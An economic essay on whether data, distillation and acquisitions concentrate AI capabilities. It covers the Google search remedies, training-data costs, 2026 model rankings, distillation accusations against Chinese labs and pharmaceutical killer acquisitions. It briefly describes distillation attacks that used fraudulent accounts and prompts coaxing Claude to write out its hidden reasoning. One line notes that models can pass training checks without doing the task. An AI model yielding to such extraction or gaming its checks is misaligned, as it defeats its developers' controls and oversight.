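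Mehta had narrowed the government's request, and a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, warned that diluting a good remedy can make it ineffective. For example, occasional data releases would help a rival answer rare queries that recur for years, but much less with queries about last week's news. Mehta also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban payments for default placement. If Allcott and colleagues are right about the importance of familiarity, the limits on exclusive contracts may help Google's rivals more than the data do.

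Generative AI was hardly an issue at the first trial, but at the remedies hearing the government presented it as a nascent competitive threat to Google. Mehta found the market for AI products highly competitive, with many entrants and plenty of capital. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85 per cent of the American market in December 2024, against 7 per cent for Google's Gemini. Google had the largest collection of search data in the world, but this was evidently not enough to give it the most popular chatbot.

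Mehta still included AI products in the remedy, so that Google could not use its position in search to dominate them. The judgment bars Google from making payments or app licences conditional on a phone maker or carrier refusing a rival's AI product, and limits contracts for placing Gemini to one year. May (2025) reports in *US judge enters final judgment in DOJ search monopolization suit against Google* that Mehta rejected the looser terms Google had proposed for AI. Approved rivals may also use the shared data to serve people through their own AI products. An AI company could in principle obtain Google's user data by becoming an approved rival, but the September opinion required such rivals to show that they planned to compete in search or search advertising, according to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*.

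Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data-sharing requirements during the appeal, arguing that it could never take back data once rivals had it. He refused in May because sharing was still months away, but he ordered the Justice Department to give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access, so that Google can ask again (order summarised in MLex, 2026). The government has also appealed, and wants the higher court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep paying Apple and others a share of its advertising revenue, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

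By the autumn, Google and the government were also disputing how to carry out the existing order. Google objected that the government's proposals went beyond it, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides asked the appeals court to give the case priority and hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. It is therefore too early to tell from the remedy how sharing data affects competition.

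### Startups and facial recognition before large language models

Young AI companies are a different case from search, which has one very large incumbent. Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth*, surveyed AI startups and found that those with proprietary training data were more likely to have raised venture capital. Investors may well have seen such data as protection against imitators. But a startup that has raised money can also afford to collect data, and a talented founder may be good at getting both data and funding. The study also measures funding, which is only an indirect indicator of product quality.

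Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, came closer to isolating the effect of data. They studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won contracts from local police and other public security agencies. Such a contract can give a company access to surveillance video for training software that it also sells to shops or banks. It also brings money, experience and a prestigious customer, any of which could help the company develop more products.

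To separate the effect of data from that of money, the researchers compared data-rich contracts with data-poor ones, based on how much surveillance video the agency could collect. They counted each company's new commercial software products before and after it won the contract. Suppose companies with data-poor contracts go from four products to six, while those with data-rich contracts go from four to nine. Both kinds of contract bring money and prestige, which can account for the two extra products in the first group. The estimated effect of data is the further three products in the second group.

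Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that data-rich contracts led to substantially more commercial software. They inferred access to video from the agencies' capacity and did not observe what each company used for training. An agency with many cameras may also set harder technical problems, and a company could learn from solving them regardless of what data it receives. A count of products also does not measure their quality. Still, this is stronger evidence than the startup survey because all the companies in the comparison had government customers. The study does not show that data concentrate an industry, since a state can give many companies access to its archives.

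### What carries over to frontier models

As with rare queries in search, more data will probably help a leading AI model most with unusual requests, such as a fault in an obscure programming language, because it already handles common ones well. The developer with the most users sees more of these unusual requests. As with search engines, it is hard to separate the effect of data from that of money.

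The size of these effects does not carry over to chatbots, because search engines and facial-recognition systems are narrow products whose quality improves directly with use. A click shows which link suited a particular search phrase, and the search engine can use that for the next person who types it. Chatbot conversations are harder to learn from. A user may leave because the answer was perfect or because it was useless, and the developer has to select and interpret such records before training on them. A language model also has less need for data on a particular question, since it can often work out an answer from related text. This should make gaps in usage data less damaging than they were for Cliqz.

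Other differences could make data more valuable to AI developers than to search engines. A programmer's corrections over an afternoon contain far more information than a click on a search result. AI customers may also respond more strongly to quality. People who search for free rarely compare search engines, but a company that spends millions on an AI service has good reason to test the alternatives, and a slightly better product could win the contract.

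## Exclusive data and the leading models of 2025 and 2026

Developers train the leading models on at least six kinds of data: public web text, licensed archives, users' conversations and corrections, work by paid experts, practice environments, and output from other models. A newcomer can get some of these for free, but others are almost impossible to buy.

### Who holds the data and what they cost

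Public web text is the cheapest training data, because a newcomer using an open archive such as Common Crawl pays only for storage, filtering and training. But much of what people post online is on platforms whose owners reserve it for their own use. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Google trains on this video but has told other companies that doing the same breaks YouTube's terms of service, according to *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026), a working paper from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Meta has trained on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, Microsoft on content from LinkedIn, Bing and the code library GitHub, and xAI on posts from X.

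Other data holders sell access to AI developers. Radsch reports that Reddit made $60 million deals with both OpenAI and Google for a steady supply of new posts, and demanded that Microsoft pay too. OpenAI's five-year licence for News Corp's newspapers, signed in 2024, could be worth more than $250 million, according to News Corp's *Wall Street Journal*. Because Reddit sold to both OpenAI and Google, neither gained an edge over the other. A newcomer can usually buy such a licence too, but $60 million would take up 60 per cent of a $100 million annual budget, compared with 2 per cent of a $3 billion one.

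A company that runs a chatbot or coding assistant has its users' conversations and corrections, and little reason to sell them to a rival. A newcomer has to attract its own users, often by offering a service below cost, or buy a company that has them, as SpaceX did with the coding tool Cursor. Even companies that have such data usually can't train on what comes from business customers, because their contracts forbid it.

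Mathematicians, doctors and programmers write worked solutions for pay, mostly through vendors such as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, puts these vendors' earnings in the billions of dollars. Mercor said in October 2025 that it paid its contractors more than $85 an hour on average. At $85 an hour, ten thousand solutions that take two hours each would cost $1.7 million in wages, which a well-funded startup can afford. The vendors generally sell to competing developers, though that can change when a customer buys a stake in one, as Meta did with Scale AI.

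Chinese developers have a harder time buying expert work. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, which draws on visits to most of the country's leading laboratories, reports no industry comparable to the American vendors. One team had tried local suppliers and given up because the quality was poor.

Practice environments are used for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful approaches more likely. An environment for programming might contain a copy of a real project with a bug in it, the tools to fix it, and hidden tests. Developers build environments themselves or buy them from specialist startups. In September 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. According to the Zyphra essay, the hard problems are making environments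 varied enough and stopping models from passing the checks without doing the task.

Anyone with a capable model can use it to generate training data, paying only for the computing power. The leading developers can use their own earlier or unreleased models. Everyone else has to use weaker models, open-weight models, or the leaders' products, whose terms of service restrict using the output to build a competitor.

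On the five conditions for a lasting advantage, the six kinds compare roughly as follows:

| Kind of data | Exclusive? | Substitutes | Value of more to a leader | How fast it goes stale | Leaks through the model's outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | No | Many | Low | Slowly | Already public |
| Licensed archives | Rarely | Many for news, few for specialist records | Low to high, by subject | Slowly, except live feeds | Facts leak easily |
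| Conversations and corrections | Yes | Few | High | Within a few model releases | Partly |
| Paid expert work | Only if commissioned privately | Other experts | High | When models master the tasks | Yes |
| Practice environments | If built in-house | A rival's own environments | High | When models master the tasks | The skill leaks, the environment mostly doesn't |
| Model-generated data | If the model is unreleased | Other strong models | High in post-training | When better models appear | Yes |

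These ratings are judgements, and the "high" entries in particular are based more on what developers spend than on published measurements. Conversations and in-house environments come closest to meeting all five conditions, but developers must constantly renew both.

Radsch would object to rating the kinds of data separately, because she argues that power comes from combining them and from controlling who may collect data in future. Google, for example, has more than 500 million users on each of 15 products. Searches can improve its language models, the models can improve its office software, and use of that software produces more data. This mechanism is plausible, and a study of any single product would miss it. However, Radsch documents which data the companies can access but does not measure how much the data improves their models.

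### Copyright as an entry cost

The first developers of large language models copied the web when few sites objected. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined a web collection that many developers train on. It found that within a year, site owners had told AI crawlers (programs that copy web pages) to stay out of about 5 per cent of the collection's text and 28 per cent of its most important and actively maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that lets sites charge for each page crawled. A developer that copied those pages in 2022 still has them, while a newcomer has to pay, do without, or ignore the owners' wishes and risk a lawsuit.

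In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But he held that Anthropic had no right to download millions of pirated books and keep them as a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but wrote that training on copyrighted books would often be unlawful because models can flood the market with competing works.

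Large companies can most easily afford a fixed cost like this. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in the month it settled, so the payment was less than 1 per cent of its value. Ross Intelligence, a startup that built a legal search tool, did not have comparable resources. Thomson Reuters sued it in 2020 for training on summaries from its Westlaw service, and Ross closed the following January, citing the cost of the case. The court rejected its fair-use defence in February 2025, four years after it closed.

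*Bartz* is weaker evidence for this argument than the size of the settlement suggests. Anthropic paid for how it acquired the books, and Alsup's ruling left developers a cheap lawful alternative, which is to buy and scan used copies. If each book costs $20 to buy and scan, a newcomer could assemble 480,000 of them for $9.6 million, less than a hundredth of what Anthropic paid. The cost of entry is a more serious problem for material that developers cannot buy used, such as forum posts, videos and this week's news, and in countries whose courts do not follow Alsup.

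Abbott and Marar, the Mercatus Center scholars, would reply that a working market for licences also widens access to data. Before such a market existed, a startup that wanted a publisher's archive had to negotiate a contract from scratch or copy the archive without permission. With standard contracts and known prices, it can buy only the part it needs. A developer of medical software, for example, doesn't need most of Reddit. Owners also have a reason to charge small buyers less, as software companies do, because a small payment is better than none.

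This reply works best for licences sold for cash. According to Radsch, Reddit's deals also committed it to using Google's cloud service and brought in OpenAI as an advertising partner. A startup with no cloud service and no advertising budget can't match such an offer even if it has the $60 million. A licensing market therefore helps newcomers with a narrow product more than those trying to build a general model that needs hundreds of licences at once.

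### Platform owners and specialist developers

If data from a large consumer platform determined who builds the best models, Google and Meta should be well ahead of companies that have never run a search engine or a social network. The rankings of late 2026 allow a rough test of this. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) gives scores on the Artificial Analysis index for the first week of November. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the score for Meta's Muse Wonder. The figures for OpenAI and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) come from the index's launch on 27 October.

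| Developer | Large consumer platform apart from its AI products | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search, YouTube, Gmail, Android | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Anthropic | None | Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 |
| OpenAI | None | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Moonshot | None | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Muse Wonder | 44 |
| Z.AI | None | GLM-5.3 | 32 |

Meta's model scored 15 points below the model from Anthropic, which has no social network, and slightly below the one from Moonshot, a startup. Other owners of large platforms did no better. When the index launched, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google held the sixth, ahead of Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. On the companion index that Raschka uses, Amazon's Ergo scored 323 in early December, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

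Google is the only platform owner at the top of the ranking, and its record is mixed. On 27 October, its best model in the ranking scored 50, eight points behind Anthropic's. The next day, Gemini 4 Carbon briefly took the lead. Google had an enormous store of searches and videos throughout, so something else must account for the changes in its position.

A platform is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI reached it without one, and Meta trails despite having one. Meta is also among the world's largest buyers of AI chips, so its lag is evidence against the argument Marty and Warin (2025) make in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, that data and computing power, more than talent or clever design, decide who can build leading models. They also write that ten times as much data or computing power can bring disproportionate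 improvements, but the scaling laws imply that each tenfold increase brings a smaller absolute gain than the one before.

But the comparison can't show that exclusive data are worthless, because the companies differ in other ways too. If Facebook's posts raised Meta's score by 5 points while a weaker research team lowered it by 20, Meta would end up 15 points behind, and the table would look exactly as it does. Staff do differ between companies, and Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. It also notes that OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of chips, developed the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

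Companies without a social network can still have user data. OpenAI has the conversations from the most popular chatbot, and Anthropic's models are widely used by programmers, whose corrections are probably more useful to a coding model than personal photos are. The comparison is evidence against the idea that any large store of personal data gives a company an advantage in AI. It does little to test the narrower idea that the right data give an advantage. Meta's own results fit that narrower idea, since a version of Muse Wonder had the highest score on one of the index's nine tests, which covers work with PDF documents.

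*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* divides China's AI developers into independent companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, and laboratories inside large technology groups, such as those of Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi. The large groups have their own user data and presumably more money for chips, yet in December the strongest Chinese open-weight model came from Moonshot. But Moonshot has been accused of taking a great deal of data from American models, so its success is not good evidence that a newcomer can do without exclusive data.

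### How distillation works

In its original, narrow sense, distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next word. If the teacher gives word w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), training reduces

−Σ p(w) × ln q(w),

where the sum runs over all words. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. A student that gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 has a loss of about 0.60. If it copies the teacher exactly, the loss falls to its minimum, about 0.38. The student learns the right answer and also how plausible the teacher finds each wrong one, which a page of ordinary text would not reveal.

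Rivals rarely see these probabilities, because a commercial model usually returns only text. Instead, they collect the stronger model's answers and train the weaker one to predict them word by word, a looser method that *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes as a form of synthetic data. Answers that include their reasoning are the most useful, since the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result. Companies therefore tend to hide their models' full reasoning, and distillers try to extract it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step.

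Training on a leading model's answers is attractive because they are far cheaper than expert solutions. At $25 per million tokens, a 2,000-token answer would cost 5 cents, compared with $170 for the two-hour expert solution. Thirteen million answers would cost $650,000, and the same number of expert solutions would cost $2.2 billion. Most of the model's answers would be worth less than an expert's work, but the price difference is large enough to make up for that. A former Alibaba engineer described the appeal in similar terms to Reuters, whose investigation AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Once an American model has answered a hard question, the Chinese team can train on the answer as often as it likes.

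The Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. They also warned that relying heavily on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

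### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks on their models, according to Lawfare. Google described one involving 100,000 queries. Anthropic gave the most detailed report, accusing three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not offer in China. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

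The White House took up the complaint in April. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*).

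The three agencies listed which models each company had targeted. They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models and said that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens of output from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also objected that DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data acquired through distillation. The agencies judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies did not say Beijing directed them.

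In the same advisory, the agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They objected to its scale and to the use of disguised accounts and resellers to hide who was asking. They recommended that American companies detect suspected distillers and, without telling them, subtly alter the answers they receive. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

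Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard method of developing AI. In talks with the US Commerce Department in July, they said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Distillation is not illegal in itself, so the American complaint is mainly about broken terms of service, fraudulent accounts and evaded regional limits. Writers, artists and publishers are also suing the American developers, CyberScoop reports, saying the companies trained on their work without permission.

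The borrowing goes in both directions. Prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. The American startup Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. This was lawful because Kimi is an open model, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would have restricted doing the same with GPT or Claude. If the accusations against Moonshot are true, American startups are learning from American models through a Chinese company.

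### How much of the narrowed gap distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a position between the two, writing that the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on selling them chips, while the Zyphra researcher who considers the effect oversold says that Zyphra also distils from other models.

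The reported volumes are large enough to matter for at least two of the companies. Developers typically use about a million prompts with good answers for the stage of post-training in which a model learns from examples, according to Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today*. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges and Moonshot's 3.4 million could have supplied several complete datasets, even if the companies discarded most of the answers. DeepSeek's 150,000 would have made up perhaps a seventh of one. These counts include only the exchanges that Anthropic detected on its own model, and the agencies also accuse DeepSeek of using models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

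Sceptics reply that most of the recent gains in reasoning and programming come from reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts and another model's answers are of little use. Copied examples make it easier to start, because a model that never solves a task has no successes to learn from, but a developer can manage without them. DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 model by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning, and it reasoned well, if less efficiently and in a slightly odd style. Lambert concludes that distillation is mattering less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of the final performance, and adds that the strongest model is often not the best one to distil from.

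Anthropic's report slightly weakens this reply. It describes DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers during reinforcement learning, and other requests that generated tens of thousands of practice tasks. Distillation can therefore supply parts of a training environment as well as examples. Lambert thinks the numbers were too small to have had a substantial effect.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's first place in computer-terminal work is some independent evidence that Moonshot added something of its own, because a model can't surpass all of its supposed teachers by copying them alone. Kimi was far behind on hard questions that require broad knowledge, and on scientific tasks, where it scored 34 per cent against 63 for GPT-6 Astra. This fits a company that is good at reinforcement learning and short of specialised data, although a shortage of chips could also explain it.

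Release dates also limit what copying can explain. The agencies list Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 among the models that Moonshot distilled for its Kimi series. Raschka dates Fable 5's release to around 9 June 2026. Kimi K3, which was available by August, came out 95 days after a public American model had reached its level. That model was therefore available by late May, before Fable 5. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, though it may help later models. Moonshot could still have distilled older American models for K3.

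Researchers have no accepted way to measure distillation's contribution directly. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues propose a framework based partly on a model's answers about its own identity. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert takes as a sign that they were trained on Claude's answers. These answers can show that copying took place, but not how much worse the model would have been without it. This evidence is also becoming less reliable, because the public web now contains so many answers from Claude and ChatGPT that a model can learn to misidentify itself without deliberate distillation.

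The clearest evidence would come from blocking distillation and seeing whether the followers fell further behind. Both the Zyphra essay and *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predict only a temporary setback, because China has enough experts to build its own data industry once developers have to pay for one. The second also predicts that independent companies would suffer most, because they distil for lack of other data, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could fall back on data from their own users. If so, an effective block would temporarily slow the Chinese followers and strengthen the country's largest technology groups against their smaller rivals.

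## Killer acquisitions: the model and the evidence from medicines

The other common explanation for capability concentration is that large companies buy young rivals. In the most extreme version, a company buys a startup to shut down a product that would have competed with its own. Economists call this a killer acquisition, and the best evidence for it comes from the drug industry.

In the 2000s the American company Questcor had a monopoly on one type of hormone drug. Its product, Acthar, treats infantile spasms and other rare, serious conditions. In 2013 Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor still in development, and did not continue the work. The Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, accused Questcor of thwarting "a nascent challenge to its Acthar monopoly". Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) describe the case in *Killer Acquisitions*,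 the study that gave the practice its name.

### Why acquired projects end

In a killer acquisition, the buyer wants the project to stop. Acquired projects also end for other reasons. In a failed integration, the buyer means to finish the project but can't, perhaps because the startup's engineers leave. In a rescue, the project is already failing and the buyer takes what is still valuable. A buyer may also want the staff or the technology for other work, and the project ends as a result. These cases look much the same to an outsider, who sees only that a company was sold and its product disappeared.

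After buying Wyeth in 2009, Pfizer cut nearly a fifth of its development pipeline. According to the review *Drug repurposing*, it dropped imagabalin, reportedly because both companies already had successful drugs that reduced anxiety. Pfizer may have been protecting existing sales, or it may have seen no point in paying for another such drug, and it is hard to tell which. Imagabalin was Pfizer's own project, and economists call it a reverse killer acquisition when the buyer abandons its own competing product.

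*Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) points out that some writers use "killer acquisition" for any purchase that removes a competitor, even if the buyer keeps the product. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only when the buyer stops the project.

### Why both sides can gain

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 from its drug. A startup has a competing drug that would cost 10 to finish and has an even chance of working. If it works, the two companies compete and each earns 40.

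The startup would finish the drug, because its expected gain is 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10. If the monopolist owned the project, success would raise its profit only from 100 to 110, because the new drug would mostly take sales from the old one. Its expected gain from finishing would be 0.5 × 10 − 10 = −5, so it would drop the project.

But the monopolist would still like to own the project. If the startup keeps it, the monopolist's profit has an even chance of falling from 100 to 40, an expected loss of 30. The monopolist would therefore pay up to 30 for a drug it intends to abandon, and the startup would accept anything above 10, so both gain from a sale at any price in between.

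Together they gain 20. Half of this is the development cost they save. The other half is profit they might have lost to competition, since two competing companies would earn 80 between them instead of 100. Patients lose the chance of a second drug and of lower prices.

In general, let p be the chance of success, k the cost of finishing, M the incumbent's profit without the new product, and B its profit if it owns both. If the startup enters, the incumbent earns D and the startup earns E. If an abandoned project has no resale value, a killer acquisition pays when

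p × (B − M) < k < p × E, and

p × (M − D) > p × E − k.

The first line means that the startup would finish the project and the incumbent would not. The second means that the incumbent would pay more than the startup expects to earn alone. Even a monopolist would finish the project if doing so cost nothing, so the motive to buy and end it exists only when the remaining development is expensive. An incumbent that is good at development may still not finish the project. In the example, a monopolist certain to succeed would spend 10 to earn 10 more, for no net gain.

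Now suppose the incumbent already has one rival. Each of them earns 40, and would earn 25 if the startup's drug succeeded. If the incumbent owned two of the three drugs, it would earn 55.

| | Monopolist | Incumbent with one rival |
|---|---|---|
| Startup's expected gain from finishing | 10 | 2.5 |
| Buyer's expected gain from finishing | −5 | −2.5 |
| Buyer's expected gain from preventing entry | 30 | 7.5 |
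| Joint gain from killing the project | 20 | 5 |

An incumbent with a rival still has the motive, but its gain is a quarter as large, because many of the new drug's sales would come from the rival. If finishing the drug cost 7 instead of 10, the monopolist would still abandon it, while the incumbent with a rival would finish it. The motive also weakens as the incumbent's patent nears expiry, since cheap copies will soon take its profits anyway.

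### Following 16,000 drug projects

Companies developing drugs register trials, file patents and apply to regulators. Pharmaprojects, a commercial database, records these steps no matter who owns the drug. Cunningham and colleagues used it to follow 16,015 projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. Other companies bought the original developers of 22 per cent of these projects.

An acquired project counted as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition (therapeutic class) and worked the same way in the body (mechanism of action). For example, two drugs that treat high blood pressure by blocking calcium channels overlap. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped in this way.

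Companies rarely announce that they have dropped a drug, so the researchers recorded whether each project showed any development activity in each year. Projects acquired by a company with no overlapping drug had a 17.5 per cent chance of activity in a given year. When the acquirer had an overlapping drug, the chance was 13.4 per cent, which is 23.4 per cent lower. The gap of 4.1 percentage points has a standard error of 1.9, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 8 points.

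Most of the difference came from projects that stopped immediately. Overlapping buyers were 15 percentage points more likely to do nothing further with a drug. Among drugs that showed some later activity, there was no significant difference, so these buyers were apparently not just slower.

As the model predicts, the effect was largest where the buyer had few competitors. In markets with few competing drugs on sale, activity was 36 per cent less likely after an overlapping purchase than after other purchases. In more crowded markets, the researchers detected no effect. If the effect were the same in both kinds of market, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Weaker evidence suggests that buyers whose own patents were close to expiry were less likely to stop a project, but the sample was small and the result depended on the statistical method.

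The timing and size of a deal can also help indicate intent. American companies must notify the authorities before closing large deals, but not small ones. Unlike other purchases, those of overlapping projects cluster just below the notification threshold. Of the drugs in deals up to 5 per cent below it, 1.8 per cent reached the market, compared with 9.1 per cent for deals up to 5 per cent above it. The researchers found no such jump around an invented threshold at a lower price. In a submission to the American authorities, Ederer and Tameez (2022) infer that managers and their lawyers know these deals harm competition. Buyers with harmless plans might also want to avoid a review, but that would not explain why so few of the drugs in deals just below the threshold reached the market.

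To estimate how common killer acquisitions are, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that overlapping purchases are of two kinds. After a killing, the project has no chance of further development. After any other purchase, it has the usual 17.5 per cent. If n is the share of killings, then

13.4 = (1 − n) × 17.5,

so n is 23.4 per cent. Overlapping purchases are 22.7 per cent of the total, which makes killings 5.3 per cent of all acquisitions, or about 46 a year. Taking the 19.9 per cent rate for projects that nobody bought as the benchmark gives 7.4 per cent, or 63 a year.

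Cunningham and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound, because buyers with overlapping products may otherwise be better than most at developing such drugs, which would hide some of the effect. But the calculation also attributes the whole gap to killer acquisitions, so the true share is smaller if buyers stop some overlapping projects for reasons other than preventing competition.

### Testing the innocent explanations

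A buyer might keep a startup's best drugs and drop the rest. To test whether this explained the gap, Cunningham and colleagues looked only at startups with a single drug, where the buyer had no such choice. The gap among these startups was 12 points, larger than in the full sample.

"Killer Acquisitions" found that buyers' drugs were no more similar in chemical structure to the acquired drug after the purchase than before. The buyers' patents were also no more likely to cite it. If buyers had wanted the technology, both similarity and citations should have increased.

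To see whether buyers wanted the staff, the researchers traced the inventors named on the startups' patents. Only 22 per cent went to work for the buyer. Those who did produced an average of 4.6 patents in the five years before the purchase and 3.2 in the five years after, while the average for inventors who went elsewhere fell only from 4.4 to 4.1. Companies that buy startups for their scientists would presumably keep more of them and use them better.

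If the purchases were rescues of struggling projects, development should have slowed beforehand and prices should have been low. Neither was true of overlapping projects. Failed integration is also an unlikely explanation, because a company already working on the same disease and mechanism should be better than others at judging and developing the drug.

### The prospect of a sale

Even if the estimate is right, a ban on killer acquisitions might not lead to more new drugs. Founders and investors may start a project because they hope to sell it. In the example, the startup expects to gain 10 by competing, so a sale price of 25 would make founding it more attractive, while a price of 10 would make no difference. The prospect of a sale may also draw founders towards near-copies of existing drugs, because those are the ones incumbents will pay to remove.

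Cunningham and colleagues therefore call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous, although they doubt killer acquisitions are the best way to encourage invention. *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond* (Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel, 2024) is less favourable to a ban, because in its model prohibiting acquisitions either reduces innovation or leaves it unchanged.

Other evidence suggests that drug mergers help development on average. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions*, an article from the consultancy Cornerstone Research, found more drug launches where there were more mergers, possibly because small companies gained funding and other resources. This is compatible with the findings on killer acquisitions, since most deals could help development while a minority, between companies with overlapping drugs, stop it.

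### Barnett's critique

The law professor Jonathan Barnett thinks regulators have relied far too heavily on the study. His *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined* (2023) raises several objections that first appeared in Madl's *Killing Innovation?* (2020). Both articles give the fall in development as 3.7 per cent, but the study's simplest comparison shows a fall of 3.7 percentage points, about a fifth of the usual rate.

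One objection is that companies might buy similar drugs as backups, because most drugs fail in trials, and drop them if their own do better. But the result held when Cunningham and colleagues counted only cases in which the buyer's drug was older than the startup's. The need for backups also doesn't explain why the effect appears mainly where competition is weak, since drugs fail in crowded markets too. And as Madl accepts, dropping a backup that would have won approval still harms competition, whatever the buyer intended.

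Barnett and Madl also point out that drugs with the same mechanism can suit different patients. Vertex, for example, sells two combination treatments for cystic fibrosis that share an ingredient but have different approved uses. Counting such drugs as overlapping probably makes the study's estimate too low, because a buyer has little reason to drop a drug that doesn't compete with its own.

Barnett thinks it matters that overlapping buyers paid no more than others, because a company protecting a monopoly should be willing to pay a premium. But such a company doesn't have to pay one if the startup will accept less. In the example, the monopolist would pay up to 30, and the startup would accept just over 10.

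The objection about hidden knowledge is harder to answer. A buyer can learn from a startup's records that a compound doesn't work, or that every drug with a certain mechanism has the same side effect. The buyer may then have a good reason to stop the project that tests based on chemical structures and patents would miss. Madl adds that the inventors in the study are mainly chemists, whose work is largely done before trials begin, so their departure reveals little about the staff who run the trials.

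The number of lost medicines may also be small. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that about 13 more projects would continue each year without overlapping purchases. Madl estimates that at most one of these a year would have reached patients. Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti (2020) argue that even rare killer acquisitions matter, because losing a product that could have replaced the incumbent's can do great harm.

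Barnett's main concern is that regulators who try to stop killer acquisitions will often block harmless deals, since by the study's own estimate 92 to 95 per cent of drug acquisitions are not killings. But this figure includes purchases without any overlap, which nobody suspects. Among overlapping purchases, the same estimates imply that 23 to 33 per cent are killings. A regulator that blocked all of these would still be wrong more often than right, but it would have good reason to examine them closely.

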